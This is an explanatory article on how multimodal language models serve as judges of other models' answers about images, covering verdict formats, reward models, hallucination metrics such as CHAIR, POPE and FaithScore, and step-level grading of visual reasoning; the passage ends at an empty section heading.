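# Language models as judges of reasoning and hallucination in multimodal evaluation

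## What a multimodal judge is and what its verdicts are used for

A multimodal judge is an AI model that grades other models' answers about images. Like other multimodal models, it is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or audio, as well as text. Since 2023, judges have taken over much of the grading that people or simple text-matching programs used to do. Researchers use their verdicts to score models on benchmarks, pick the best of several answers, and train new models.

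Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, describe a typical item, which shows a park bench and asks for the name of the park. One model gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on the bench. Another correctly replied that the name was not visible. Human annotators preferred the correct reply, but the judge, given the same image and grading instructions, chose the invented name. Yet when the researchers asked the judge the park question directly, it answered that the picture gave no way to tell, so an inability to read the image does not explain the error. Zou and colleagues attribute it to a general tendency to favour whichever answer offers more information.

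Each of the two replies is a candidate answer, and the judge's choice between them is its verdict. A preference pair is a question with two candidate answers, one of which people have labelled as better. Judge accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people preferred, so a judge that picked at random would score about 50%.

### What goes in and what comes out

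Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material to grade, C is the context the researcher adds, ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. For questions about images, x consists of the image, the question and one or more candidate answers. C is mostly instructions on what counts as good, what to ignore and what form the verdict should take. Sometimes the researcher adds a reference answer, a known correct answer or description for the judge to grade against.

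One of the prompts from Zou and colleagues has all of these parts. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It then writes a sentence or two of analysis and ends with the letter of the better answer. A judge can assess five of these six qualities from the text alone and really needs the image only for accuracy, which may be part of what went wrong with the bench.

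A judge's verdicts can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite the instructions for a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, over at most five rounds, without changing the judge's weights. The task was to label images as safe or unsafe, and the judge's agreement with human labels rose from 67% to 82%. The number of criteria in one prompt also affects verdicts. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of answers one criterion at a time, then gave judges the same criteria either singly or all together. On reasoning tasks, giving all the criteria together lowered the average accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 69.8% to 63.2%, but raised that of the newer GPT-5 from 77.4% to 79.6%.

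Verdicts come in three main formats. The judge can score a single answer, say from 1 to 5; choose the better of two answers, with or without the option of a tie; or rank a batch of answers from best to worst. A label such as "correct" or "incorrect" is in effect a score with only two values. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the three formats in an early benchmark for multimodal judges.

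A score is easy to average and doesn't require a second answer, but the judge has to apply the scale consistently, and several judges in early 2024 gave nearly every answer about 4 out of 5. Choosing the better of two answers requires no scale, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good, so some prompts allow two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". It also takes 15 verdicts to compare every pair among six answers, while ranking all six takes one.

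Some judges return more than a verdict. The judge in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) gives a score, an error type (such as hallucination, or refusing a question the evaluated model should have answered) and a written explanation.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest way to get a judge is to take a strong general model and write instructions for it. The park-bench judge was made this way. Such a judge needs no training, and the researcher can change the criteria by editing the instructions. The usual precautions, such as shuffling which answer comes first, are also handled through prompting.

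A fine-tuned judge is a general model trained further on examples of graded answers. This can bring it closer to human opinion, but it requires labels, and Pan and colleagues point out that each new task or dataset may need fresh training. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to avoid this by training one judge on several judging tasks at once, because judges trained on a single task did poorly on others. The kind of label also matters. Xiong and colleagues found that judges fine-tuned on overall preferences became better at assessing whether an answer refers to what is in the picture, but not at applying separate criteria separately.

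The third kind is a reward model that outputs only a number. Its developers take a language model and add a small final layer, or "head", that produces a single value r for each answer in place of text. They usually train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two values into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training pushes the values apart until the formula gives high probability to the answers that people preferred. If A's value is 2 higher than the other answer's, for instance, the formula gives an 88% chance that A is the preferred answer. The probabilities depend only on the gap between values, so adding 10 to every value would change none of them. A value of 3.1 from such a model is therefore not a score on a fixed scale.

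In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list the lack of any explanation among the main drawbacks of these models. In the park bench example, a reward model would have given the invented name a higher number with no reason attached. An in-between design is to ask an ordinary language model whether an answer is correct and read off the probability it assigns to the word "yes", which yields a number without a special head.

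A reward is any verdict that is turned into a number and used to select answers or train a model. It can come from a reward model or from a prompted judge that writes long explanations.

### Why model judges displaced the older methods

Human grading is slow. For *Multi-Crit*, nine doctoral students in computer science spent 289 hours producing 1,425 usable judgments, or about twelve minutes for each. Three people reviewed every item, and the project leads discarded cases on which the three disagreed. Spending that much time is reasonable for a benchmark that researchers build once, but impractical for a developer who wants to grade thousands of answers every time a model changes.

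The cheap alternative was to compare the text of an answer with a reference. BLEU and ROUGE, standard metrics for translations and summaries, count the words and phrases that the two texts share. Suppose the reference for the bench question is "The name of the park is not visible in the image." An answer that drops the word "not" shares ten of the eleven words but means the opposite, while the correct answer "No sign here tells us what it is called" shares only one. Metrics that compare numerical representations of the texts (embeddings) depend less on exact wording, but Chen and colleagues also included them among the methods that missed the context of an answer and could not apply detailed criteria.

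In 2023 researchers began to report that language models agreed with people better than these metrics did, first on text and within months on images. In November 2023, *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on grading single answers and comparing pairs, and reported promising agreement with people but trouble with complex real-world reasoning. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* followed in early 2024 with a larger set of human labels, and by 2026 Wu and colleagues described multimodal judges as widely adopted. People still do some of the grading, but much of it is now used to test the judges.

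### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use of a judge is to produce benchmark scores. It grades a model's answers to a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and the average becomes the published score. The judge's role can also be small and easy to overlook. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) tested how well models read simple shapes and grids, and used GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test, to extract the final answer from each long reply before checking it.

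Developers also use judges to select answers without changing the model that writes them. The model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores or compares them, and the user sees only the one the judge prefers.

In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* suggests also using its judge this way, to reduce hallucinations and unnecessary refusals.

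In a benchmark, the judge compares answers from different models, which often differ in style and quality, while in selection and training it mostly compares answers from one model, which may differ only in a detail. Xiong and colleagues designed their test to cover both kinds of comparison, with 244 of its 425 pairs coming from two different models and 181 from the same model answering twice.

A wrong verdict also does more harm in training than in a benchmark. The park-bench verdict is only one wrong mark among many in a benchmark, but a model rewarded for inventing names during training will tend to invent more of them.

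### Aliases, snapshots and open weights

Many of the strongest judges run on their makers' servers. A researcher sends a request with a model name in it, and the provider decides which model that name reaches. If the name is an alias, the provider can point it to different models over time. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer noted that "gpt-4o" pointed to the version of 6 August 2024 and wanted to know when that had started. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, the alias "gpt-5.6" sends requests to "gpt-5.6-sol".

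A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says it will not alter. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform, while aliases switch to a new snapshot when one appears. From the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic also treats undated names such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" as fixed snapshots. Providers can still shut down a snapshot. In another forum thread, *Clarification needed*, a developer passed on OpenAI's notice that it will shut down four GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026.

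Open weights avoid both problems because the developer publishes the model's parameters for download, and no provider can change or withdraw a copy that someone has kept. This matters because two versions of a judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the judge in the experiment with rewritten instructions, has open weights.

### Hallucination and faulty reasoning

Many of the questions that judges handle are about whether the model made something up about the image or whether it reasoned correctly about what the image shows.

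A visual hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image does not support, such as the inscription on the bench. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts these errors by whether they concern an object (apples described as peaches), an attribute of an object (the wrong shape or colour for a clock) or the scene as a whole (something described as being to the right of an object when it is on the left). Its definition of hallucination also includes conflicts with general knowledge, such as identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) uses the narrower sense of a mismatch between text and picture.

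Multimodal reasoning means drawing a conclusion from what an image shows, usually in several steps. *ThinkWise* (2026) counts a failure as a reasoning error only if the model read the image correctly and went wrong afterwards. It puts misreadings in a separate category. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67% of the errors in its sample to misreadings. In one geometry problem, the model attached the label x to the wrong side of the figure.

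An item from *Multi-Crit* shows that a model can reason correctly and still hallucinate. The question is whether a picture contains more green buses than blue school buses. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted one green bus and no blue ones and correctly answered yes, but it also stated that nothing in the picture looked like a school bus of any colour, although there was one. A model that described every vehicle correctly, counted one green bus and no blue school buses, and then answered no would have failed at reasoning without hallucinating.

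A model can misread an image and still give the correct answer. Kanade and Ganu took 150 images from logic puzzles and asked models to solve each puzzle and answer a simple question about what was in the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 41% of the puzzles, but it had misread the image in 29% of those correct solutions. A judge that checked only the final answer would have passed every solution with a misread image.

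## Judging hallucination: checking an answer's claims against the image

A grader must compare an answer's claims with the image to catch a misreading. The simplest method matches the objects named in the answer against a list of objects in the image, and it needs no judge. Alternatively, a judge can read a human description of the image, look at the image itself, or check the answer's claims one at a time.

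These procedures can give the same caption very different scores. Suppose a photo shows a dog on a red couch, with a potted plant beside it and a painting on the wall. A model writes: "The photo shows a dog and a cat. There is a green couch. There is also a painting." The caption makes five claims: there is a dog, a cat, a couch and a painting, and the couch is green. The claims about the cat and the colour are false. The caption also leaves out the plant.

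### Object lists: CHAIR and POPE

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) because the usual scores, based on similarity to human captions, could be higher for captions that mentioned objects not in the image. In one example, a caption that put a woman on a non-existent bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity measure, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54.

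CHAIR works on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators labelled 80 kinds of object. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to map them to the 80 objects, so that "player" counts as a person. Special rules keep a hot dog from counting as a dog. The program then computes two rates:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

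CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues count an object as hallucinated if it appears neither in the annotators' labels nor in the captions that people wrote for the image. They needed both sources because using either alone made the hallucination rate too high. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the human captions leave out many objects that the labels include.

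In the example, CHAIR identifies the dog, the cat and the couch, and marks the cat as hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 1/3. It skips the painting, which is not one of the 80 objects, and cannot check the couch's colour. If the model had left out the cat and kept the green couch, the caption would have scored a perfect 0.

Checking only whether objects are present still covers many errors. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors in 895 pairs of answers that small judges had found hard. In 531 pairs (59%), the error was about whether something was in the picture. Wrong attributes and wrong counts each made up about 7%.

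Matching words without their context causes other errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list several in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. If a caption of an empty park calls it a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR marks "people" as hallucinated. It also counts the colour orange as a fruit, which happened so often with two of the newer models that the researchers dropped the word from their main analysis. CHAIR also misses some hallucinations, such as an invented second person in a photo that contains only one.

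CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the caption prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 to 99 words, and its CHAIR_i rose from 14.8% to 30.2%. Two other models swapped places in the ranking. Longer captions give a model more chances to make errors, and errors are more common towards the end of a caption.

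Li, Du and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative. The model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of writing a caption. The usual version has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The researchers choose the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last version is the hardest because a model trained on many photos of keyboards next to mice may report a mouse when the picture shows only a keyboard.

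Because the correct answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no", a model that almost always answers "yes" is right only about half the time. In the original test with random objects, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96% of the questions, so it was right about nearly every object that was present, but its overall accuracy was only 53%.

For the photo of the dog, POPE might ask about the dog, the couch and the plant, and then about a cat, a chair and a person. A model that wrongly says yes to the cat and gets the rest right scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. It gets credit for the plant, which it left out of its caption, and no question asks about the colour or the painting. The model might also correctly say there is no cat when asked directly, and score 100% even though its caption mentioned one. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*,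 saw such mismatches between yes/no answers and detailed descriptions, and gave them as a reason to use open questions.

POPE's labels have also become a problem as models have improved. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-labelled all 500 images. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one image, for instance, a scooter was labelled as a motorcycle. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. This imbalance favours models that readily answer "yes", because they get credit for objects that aren't there. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models on F1, POPE's main score, which combines precision and recall.

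The effect of label errors can be larger for a strong system. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a method that answers some questions after a single look at the image. Of these answers, 234 counted as wrong under the original POPE labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors.

### A judge that reads a description

A list of objects isn't enough to grade answers to open questions, such as why something is happening or where a photo was taken. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench for such questions, with 96 image-question pairs covering eight question types. The judge, GPT-4, works only from text and doesn't see the image. It receives the question, the names of some objects in the image, a human-written reference answer and the candidate answer.

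The judge gives each answer a single score from 0 to 6 that covers both hallucination and informativeness. Scores from 0 to 2 mean the answer contains hallucination, while scores from 3 to 6 mean it contains none, with more informative answers scoring higher in that range. The evaluation script published with the benchmark specifies gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, as the judge.

Suppose the reference for the example is "A dog is lying on a red couch next to a potted plant." A judge without the image can detect that "green" contradicts the reference, but it can't tell the true painting from the false cat, because the reference mentions neither. The caption scores at most 2 whether or not the judge accepts the painting, since the scale doesn't count errors. If the model corrected its two mistakes, a judge that accepted the painting would give 3 or more, while one that rejected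 it would still give 2 or less.

*RLHF-V* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the text descriptions of the images were incomplete. It kept GPT-4's ratings of informativeness but had people assess the hallucinations. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), researchers reviewed answers on which their models had commonly won or lost, and disagreed with about 20% of the scores. The disagreements included hallucinated answers that had passed and valid ones that had failed. These answers were not chosen at random, so the error rate over the whole benchmark could differ.

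### A judge that sees the image

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* addresses this problem with MMHALBench-Vision, a variant that gives GPT-4o the image along with the original text information and keeps the same prompt and scale. In the example, such a judge could see the painting on the wall and accept it. It could also check colours, counts and positions missing from the text. Because the variant also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a difference between old and new scores can't be attributed to the image alone.

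A judge that sees the image can still misread it, perhaps in the same way as the model it is grading, or give it little weight, as the park-bench judge did. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses a text-only judge, citing earlier results in which language models given detailed image descriptions outperformed multimodal judges that saw the image.

Whether to give the judge a text description or the image depends on which is more reliable for the question, the description or the judge's reading of the image. A reference answer is usually enough for "How many buses are there?" But no practical reference lists every true thing a model might mention in a long free description, so a judge without the image has to guess whether the unlisted claims are true.

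### Checking one claim at a time

A single score for a whole answer hides which statements were wrong. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, split the grading into three steps:

1. A language model (ChatGPT) divides the answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. "A man is standing by a car" describes the image. "He may be waiting for a friend" is analysis, and drops out.
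2. The same model breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts, each of which states one thing about an object, a relation, a colour, a count or some other property.
3. A multimodal model compares each fact with the image and returns 1 if the image supports it and 0 if not.

With equal weights, the score is the share of facts that the image supports:

FaithScore = Σ s(e_j, I) / n

where e_j is one of the n facts, I is the image and s is the result of the check. There is also a sentence-level version, 1 − S_h/S, in which S is the number of descriptive pieces and S_h the number of those with a hallucination.

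If every step works, the example caption scores 0.6 because three of its five facts are supported. Its sentence-level score is 0.33 because two of its three sentences contain an error. No one has to write a reference, and the claim about the painting counts as true because the painting is in the image.

The steps do not always work. ChatGPT labelled 91% of the pieces correctly, but if it mistakes a description for analysis, any false claims in that piece go unchecked. The best of the seven models tested for the last step judged 85% of the claims correctly. If its errors were independent, it would judge all five claims in the example correctly only 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

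Errors in the last step also narrow the range of scores. Suppose the checker is right 85% of the time on both true and false claims, and a share p of the claims is true. The average score is then 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.7p. A perfect answer averages 0.85, and a real gap of ten points between two models appears as seven. These checkers date from 2023, and a more accurate one would narrow the range less.

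RLAIF-V, one of the sources of the answer pairs in *VL-RewardBench*, labels training data by claim splitting, in a method called "divide and conquer". A language model splits each answer into claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question. An open-weight multimodal model then answers the questions given the image, and rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, so the example caption gets −2. When two answers to the same question have different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair.

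A model can raise its share of true claims by adding safe ones, but this doesn't reduce its error count. If the model added five true claims such as "there is a floor" and "there is a wall" to its caption, its FaithScore would rise from 0.6 (three of five claims true) to 0.8 (eight of ten), while its RLAIF-V score would stay at −2 because the caption would still contain two errors.

The table gives the results for the original caption, assuming that the judges and checkers make no mistakes about what they can see.

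| Procedure | Errors it can catch here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | the cat | 33% of objects hallucinated |
| POPE | the cat, if the model says yes when asked | 83% accuracy |
| Text-only judge on the MMHal-Bench scale | the cat and the colour, but it may also reject the painting | 0 to 2 out of 6 |
| FaithScore | the cat and the colour | 0.6 |
| RLAIF-V labelling | the cat and the colour | −2 |

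### Agreement with people and between metrics

Yan and colleagues ran several of these benchmarks on 20 versions of nine open models from 2023, using GPT-4o wherever a benchmark needed a judge. People checked a sample of the answers for each benchmark, and the researchers correlated the automatic scores with the human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

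POPE's scores had the highest correlation with human grades, at 0.96, compared with 0.88 for CHAIR on the AMBER benchmark's captions and 0.75 for MMHal-Bench. But the people grading POPE checked the same short yes/no answers as the program did, which leaves little room for disagreement. The 0.96 shows that POPE grades its own questions well, but not that a model with a good POPE score will invent less in a long description.

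The order of the models changed when Yan and colleagues reworded the questions. They turned POPE's questions into negative ones, with the opposite correct answers, which should make no difference to a model that looks at the picture. Yet the scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.36. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, and it said yes to just 2% of the reworded questions. The correlation for CHAIR was 0.53. When the instruction changed from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image", the average caption from one InstructBLIP model shrank from 105 words to 10, and the model's hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. The correlation for MMHal-Bench was higher, at 0.88.

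Yan and colleagues built their own benchmark, HQH, in which the judge has a more concrete task than picking a score. It decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any further false claims. The correlation with human ratings was 0.96, far higher than on MMHal-Bench with the same judge. HQH also has different questions and manually checked references, so the new format may not account for the whole difference.

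Counting false extra claims separately catches errors that grading only the main answer would miss. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32.1% of the questions, and GPT-4o to 33.0%. With the false extra claims included, 42.2% of GLM-4V-9B's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 37.0% of GPT-4o's.

Different metrics can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF to hallucinate less and reported a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other models. But in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) ran CHAIR on the 7B version and found a hallucinated object in 57% of its captions, compared with 49% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-RLHF's captions were a third longer, which probably explains part of the gap. LLaVA-1.5 is also newer than the models in the original comparison, so the two results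 don't directly contradict each other.

According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure of faithfulness to the image has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR, POPE and some task-specific probes. This is sensible as long as they don't treat the scores as measurements of the same thing.

### Missing details, omissions and refusals

True details missing from the reference cause the most trouble when the reference is a short text. CHAIR largely avoids this problem by considering only 80 kinds of object, for which the COCO annotators searched every image. The annotators missed some objects, such as people behind glass, but the 1.7% error rate among POPE's "no" labels suggests that this is fairly rare.

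*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes ALOHa, a successor to CHAIR. A language model extracts every visible object that a caption mentions, and a program then matches these objects by meaning to the ones in the reference. ALOHa can therefore catch an invented violin, which CHAIR would skip because violins are outside its vocabulary. But extending the vocabulary brings back the risk of penalising an object that is in the image, such as a painting, if nothing similar appears in the reference.

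Most of these scores don't penalize omissions, so they reward saying less. An accurate caption as short as "The photo shows a dog" gets a perfect score from CHAIR, FaithScore and RLAIF-V. Rohrbach and colleagues accepted this for captions, which are summaries and need not mention everything. They also cited a study of visually impaired people, some of whom preferred correctness and others coverage.

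Researchers can report coverage next to the hallucination rate. CapMAS, a benchmark described in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026), scores factuality and coverage separately. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports F1 beside CHAIR to separate models that hallucinate less from models that only describe less. If the objects to be found are the dog, the couch and the plant, the example caption names two of them and one false object, so its precision and recall are both 2/3 and its F1 is 0.67. "The photo shows a dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. F1 ranks the caption with the invented cat above the short, entirely correct one, which is the wrong order for a user who can't see the picture and needs to trust every word.

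Mañas and colleagues measured the trade-off between avoiding hallucinations and coverage, the share of an image's objects that a caption mentions. They had LLaVA-1.5 write 30 candidates for each next sentence and kept the one their reward models scored highest. When they rewarded only avoiding hallucinations, CHAIR_i fell from 15.1% to 4.5%, but coverage also fell, from 81.3% to 76.0%. Rewarding only coverage raised it to 85.2% but raised CHAIR_i to 24.2%. With a quarter of the weight on avoiding hallucinations and the rest on coverage, CHAIR_i was 7.7%, about half the original rate, and coverage was 81.6%, about the same as before.

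A correct refusal contains few claims to check. Sun and colleagues' paper includes a question about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image is parked and has no rider. Two models answered "a woman" and "a man". LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not give enough information, and added that the rider could be a man or a woman. The researchers present this as the less hallucinated answer, and it is, although it does not explicitly say that there is no rider.

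POPE accepts only yes or no, so it doesn't allow such an answer. CHAIR would probably count "a man or a woman" as an invented person if nobody appears in the photo, just as it does with the hypothetical people in the empty park. FaithScore may find no descriptive claims, and its formula would then divide zero by zero. RLAIF-V would find nothing to reject and give the refusal its top score, but it would give the same score to a refusal when the rider was in plain view.

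The MMHal-Bench scale handles the case better. An uninformative refusal with no hallucination gets a 3, higher than any answer with a hallucination. The judge can also distinguish a justified refusal from an evasive one, provided the reference states that nobody is riding the motorcycle.

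## Judging reasoning: final answers, written steps and explanations

A judge can check the claims in a caption in any order, but each step in the solution to a problem relies on earlier ones, and together they lead to a final answer. *ViLBench* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a geometry problem in which a model has to find the perimeter of a parallelogram from a diagram. The sides are 10 m and 12 m long, so the answer is 44 m. One solution took the 12 m to be the height, calculated a side of 13.9 m from it, and arrived at 47.7 m. The calculations were all correct, but they started from a misreading of the diagram.

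There are three ways to grade this solution. A program can compare 47.7 with the known answer, 44. A judge can go through the written steps and mark the one that is wrong about the diagram. Without the correct answer, a judge can look at the diagram and decide whether the whole solution is right.

### Matching the final answer

*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses only multiple-choice questions and questions with numerical answers, which makes answers easy to check. Models tend to reply in whole paragraphs, so GPT-4 first extracts the short answer from the response. A program then converts it to the required form, such as an option letter or an integer, and compares it with the known answer. In a trial on 200 responses, GPT-4 extracted more than 99.5% of the answers correctly. Extraction is mostly copying, and a much smaller model could probably do it today.

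Matching is harder when answers can use any wording. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, apply fixed rules first. For example, two numbers match if they are within 5% of each other, and two texts match if they differ only in capitalization or punctuation. If no rule settles the case, a language model reads both answers without the image and decides whether they mean the same thing, as "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" do. The rules have to suit the question. A 5% margin is sensible for a value read off a chart, but not for a year, because it would accept 1950 in place of 2016.

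Matching final answers also gives credit to models that misread the image but answer correctly, as in Kanade and Ganu's puzzle test. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) raises the opposite complaint, using an example in which three models get a problem wrong with reasoning of quite different quality, yet all would score zero. The parallelogram solution would also score zero, the same as a random guess.

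### Grading each written step

Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 grade the steps. It first extracts the key steps from a solution without seeing the question or the correct answer, because it might otherwise start solving the problem itself. The judge then receives the question, the diagram and the correct answer, scores each step and explains any errors. The method has no fixed list of expected steps, since a problem can have several valid solutions.

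The worry about judges solving the problem was justified. *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that QVQ-72B-preview, a model trained to reason at length, often answered the original question instead of grading the steps as instructed. It scored 42.4% at finding wrong steps, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model of the same size, scored 72.8%.

A judge trained to score steps is called a process reward model, and one that scores only the result is an outcome reward model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, trained a judge that reads a solution one step at a time and predicts "+" or "−" after each. The score s_i of a step is the probability of "+", and the score of a solution with n steps is the average:

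S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Averaging the scores of individual steps can hide a fatal error. If a judge gives nine steps a 1 and one step a 0, the solution scores 0.9, even if the bad step invalidates everything after it. Using the lowest step score would avoid this, but it would also give a low score to a solution that contains a mistake but later corrects it.

Errors in the step scores also carry over into a solution's average. A step judge called URSA gave the correct parallelogram solution scores of 0.926, 0.930 and 0.297, for an average of 0.718. The lowest score went to the final calculation, which was correct. The wrong solution averaged higher, at 0.891, and its step that mistook 12 m for the height got 0.914.

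Tu and colleagues compared several ways of combining step scores. GPT-4o wrote up to 16 solutions to each question in five benchmarks, and seven judges from 2024 and early 2025 scored every step from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the solution that each judge scored highest and checked its final answer. Using only the last step's score worked better than averaging all the steps on four benchmarks, by an average of 0.3 points. Averaging all the steps worked better by 1.7 points on the fifth, which has questions about everyday photos. On two benchmarks, the researchers also tried averaging the last few steps. Averaging the last two worked best, but it beat the last step alone by only 0.41 and 0.57 points. On MathVista's smaller test set of 1,000 questions, 0.57 points is about six questions.

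Both ways of scoring gave nearly the same result. Whether the information was in the text or the picture made more difference. On MathVerse problems that spell out most of the information in words, using a judge to choose the answer raised accuracy from 58.9%, the score for GPT-4o's single default answer, to about 62%. On problems where the model has to get more from the diagram, using a judge lowered accuracy from 51.0% to about 49%.

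Tu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 600 questions on which step scores should help, choosing questions where six open-weight judges had done better with all the step scores than with only the last one. On these questions, step scoring raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's selected answers from 28.1% to 31.1%, but made no difference for OpenAI's o1. The three judges used in this comparison had all helped to pick the questions, so even the gain for GPT-4o is weak evidence that step scoring helps on other questions. Wang and colleagues found that step scoring consistently beat scoring the whole answer when choosing among eight solutions. They used a judge trained for the task, while Tu and colleagues used general models with instructions, which may account for the difference.

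### How well judges find wrong steps

VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues published with their judge, tests the step verdicts directly. It has 2,866 solutions written by leading models of the time. People labelled 16,585 of the 26,950 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral because they added nothing to the reasoning. Because newer models sometimes notice an error and recover, a judge must find every wrong step, rather than only the first as in earlier text benchmarks.

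The benchmark uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Accuracy would give a lenient judge too high a score. If neutral steps are excluded, a judge that called every step correct would have an accuracy of 68%, but its F1 would be 81% on correct steps and 0% on incorrect ones, for a macro F1 of 41%.

Specialised training improves judges. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), it raised the macro F1 of a small 3B model by 16%, to about the level of GPT-4o. The judge in *VRPRM* (2025), which reasons in words before it scores a step, reached 69.2%, 7 points above Wang and colleagues' judge. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) reports 62.2% for the best of the judges it compares. It pools the steps differently, so the two figures don't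 show which judge is better, but both show that judges still get many steps wrong.

*VLRMBench* shows which errors judges miss. Ruan and colleagues started with 1,000 solutions that three PhD volunteers had checked, then had GPT-4o insert a particular kind of flaw into some steps. The judge had to label each flawed step 1 and the rest 0. The benchmark has 12,634 questions in 12 tasks, eight of which are about steps. The table gives F1 scores for two of the strongest judges tested, both from early 2025 or before. The scores give more weight to whichever kind of step is rarer, correct or flawed.

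| Flaw inserted into the steps | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning error | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| The same error in confident wording | 70.4% | 65.7% |
| Wrong number or symbol | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| Invented or overlooked object | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Wrong attribute, such as colour | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| Detail from the wrong image | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| Repeated content | 41.7% | 53.7% |
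| Wrong position | 37.9% | 40.8% |

Both judges were worst at noticing that something was in the wrong place, although only 126 questions tested this. Long solutions were also harder to judge. GPT-4o's score for general errors fell from 77.8% on solutions with up to ten steps to 68.6% on those with more than 15.

Words like "definitely" and "without a doubt" made the errors harder to find, though they shouldn't affect a verdict. Performance fell by 5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by an average of about 7 points for the models under 10B parameters.

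### Judging a solution without a known answer

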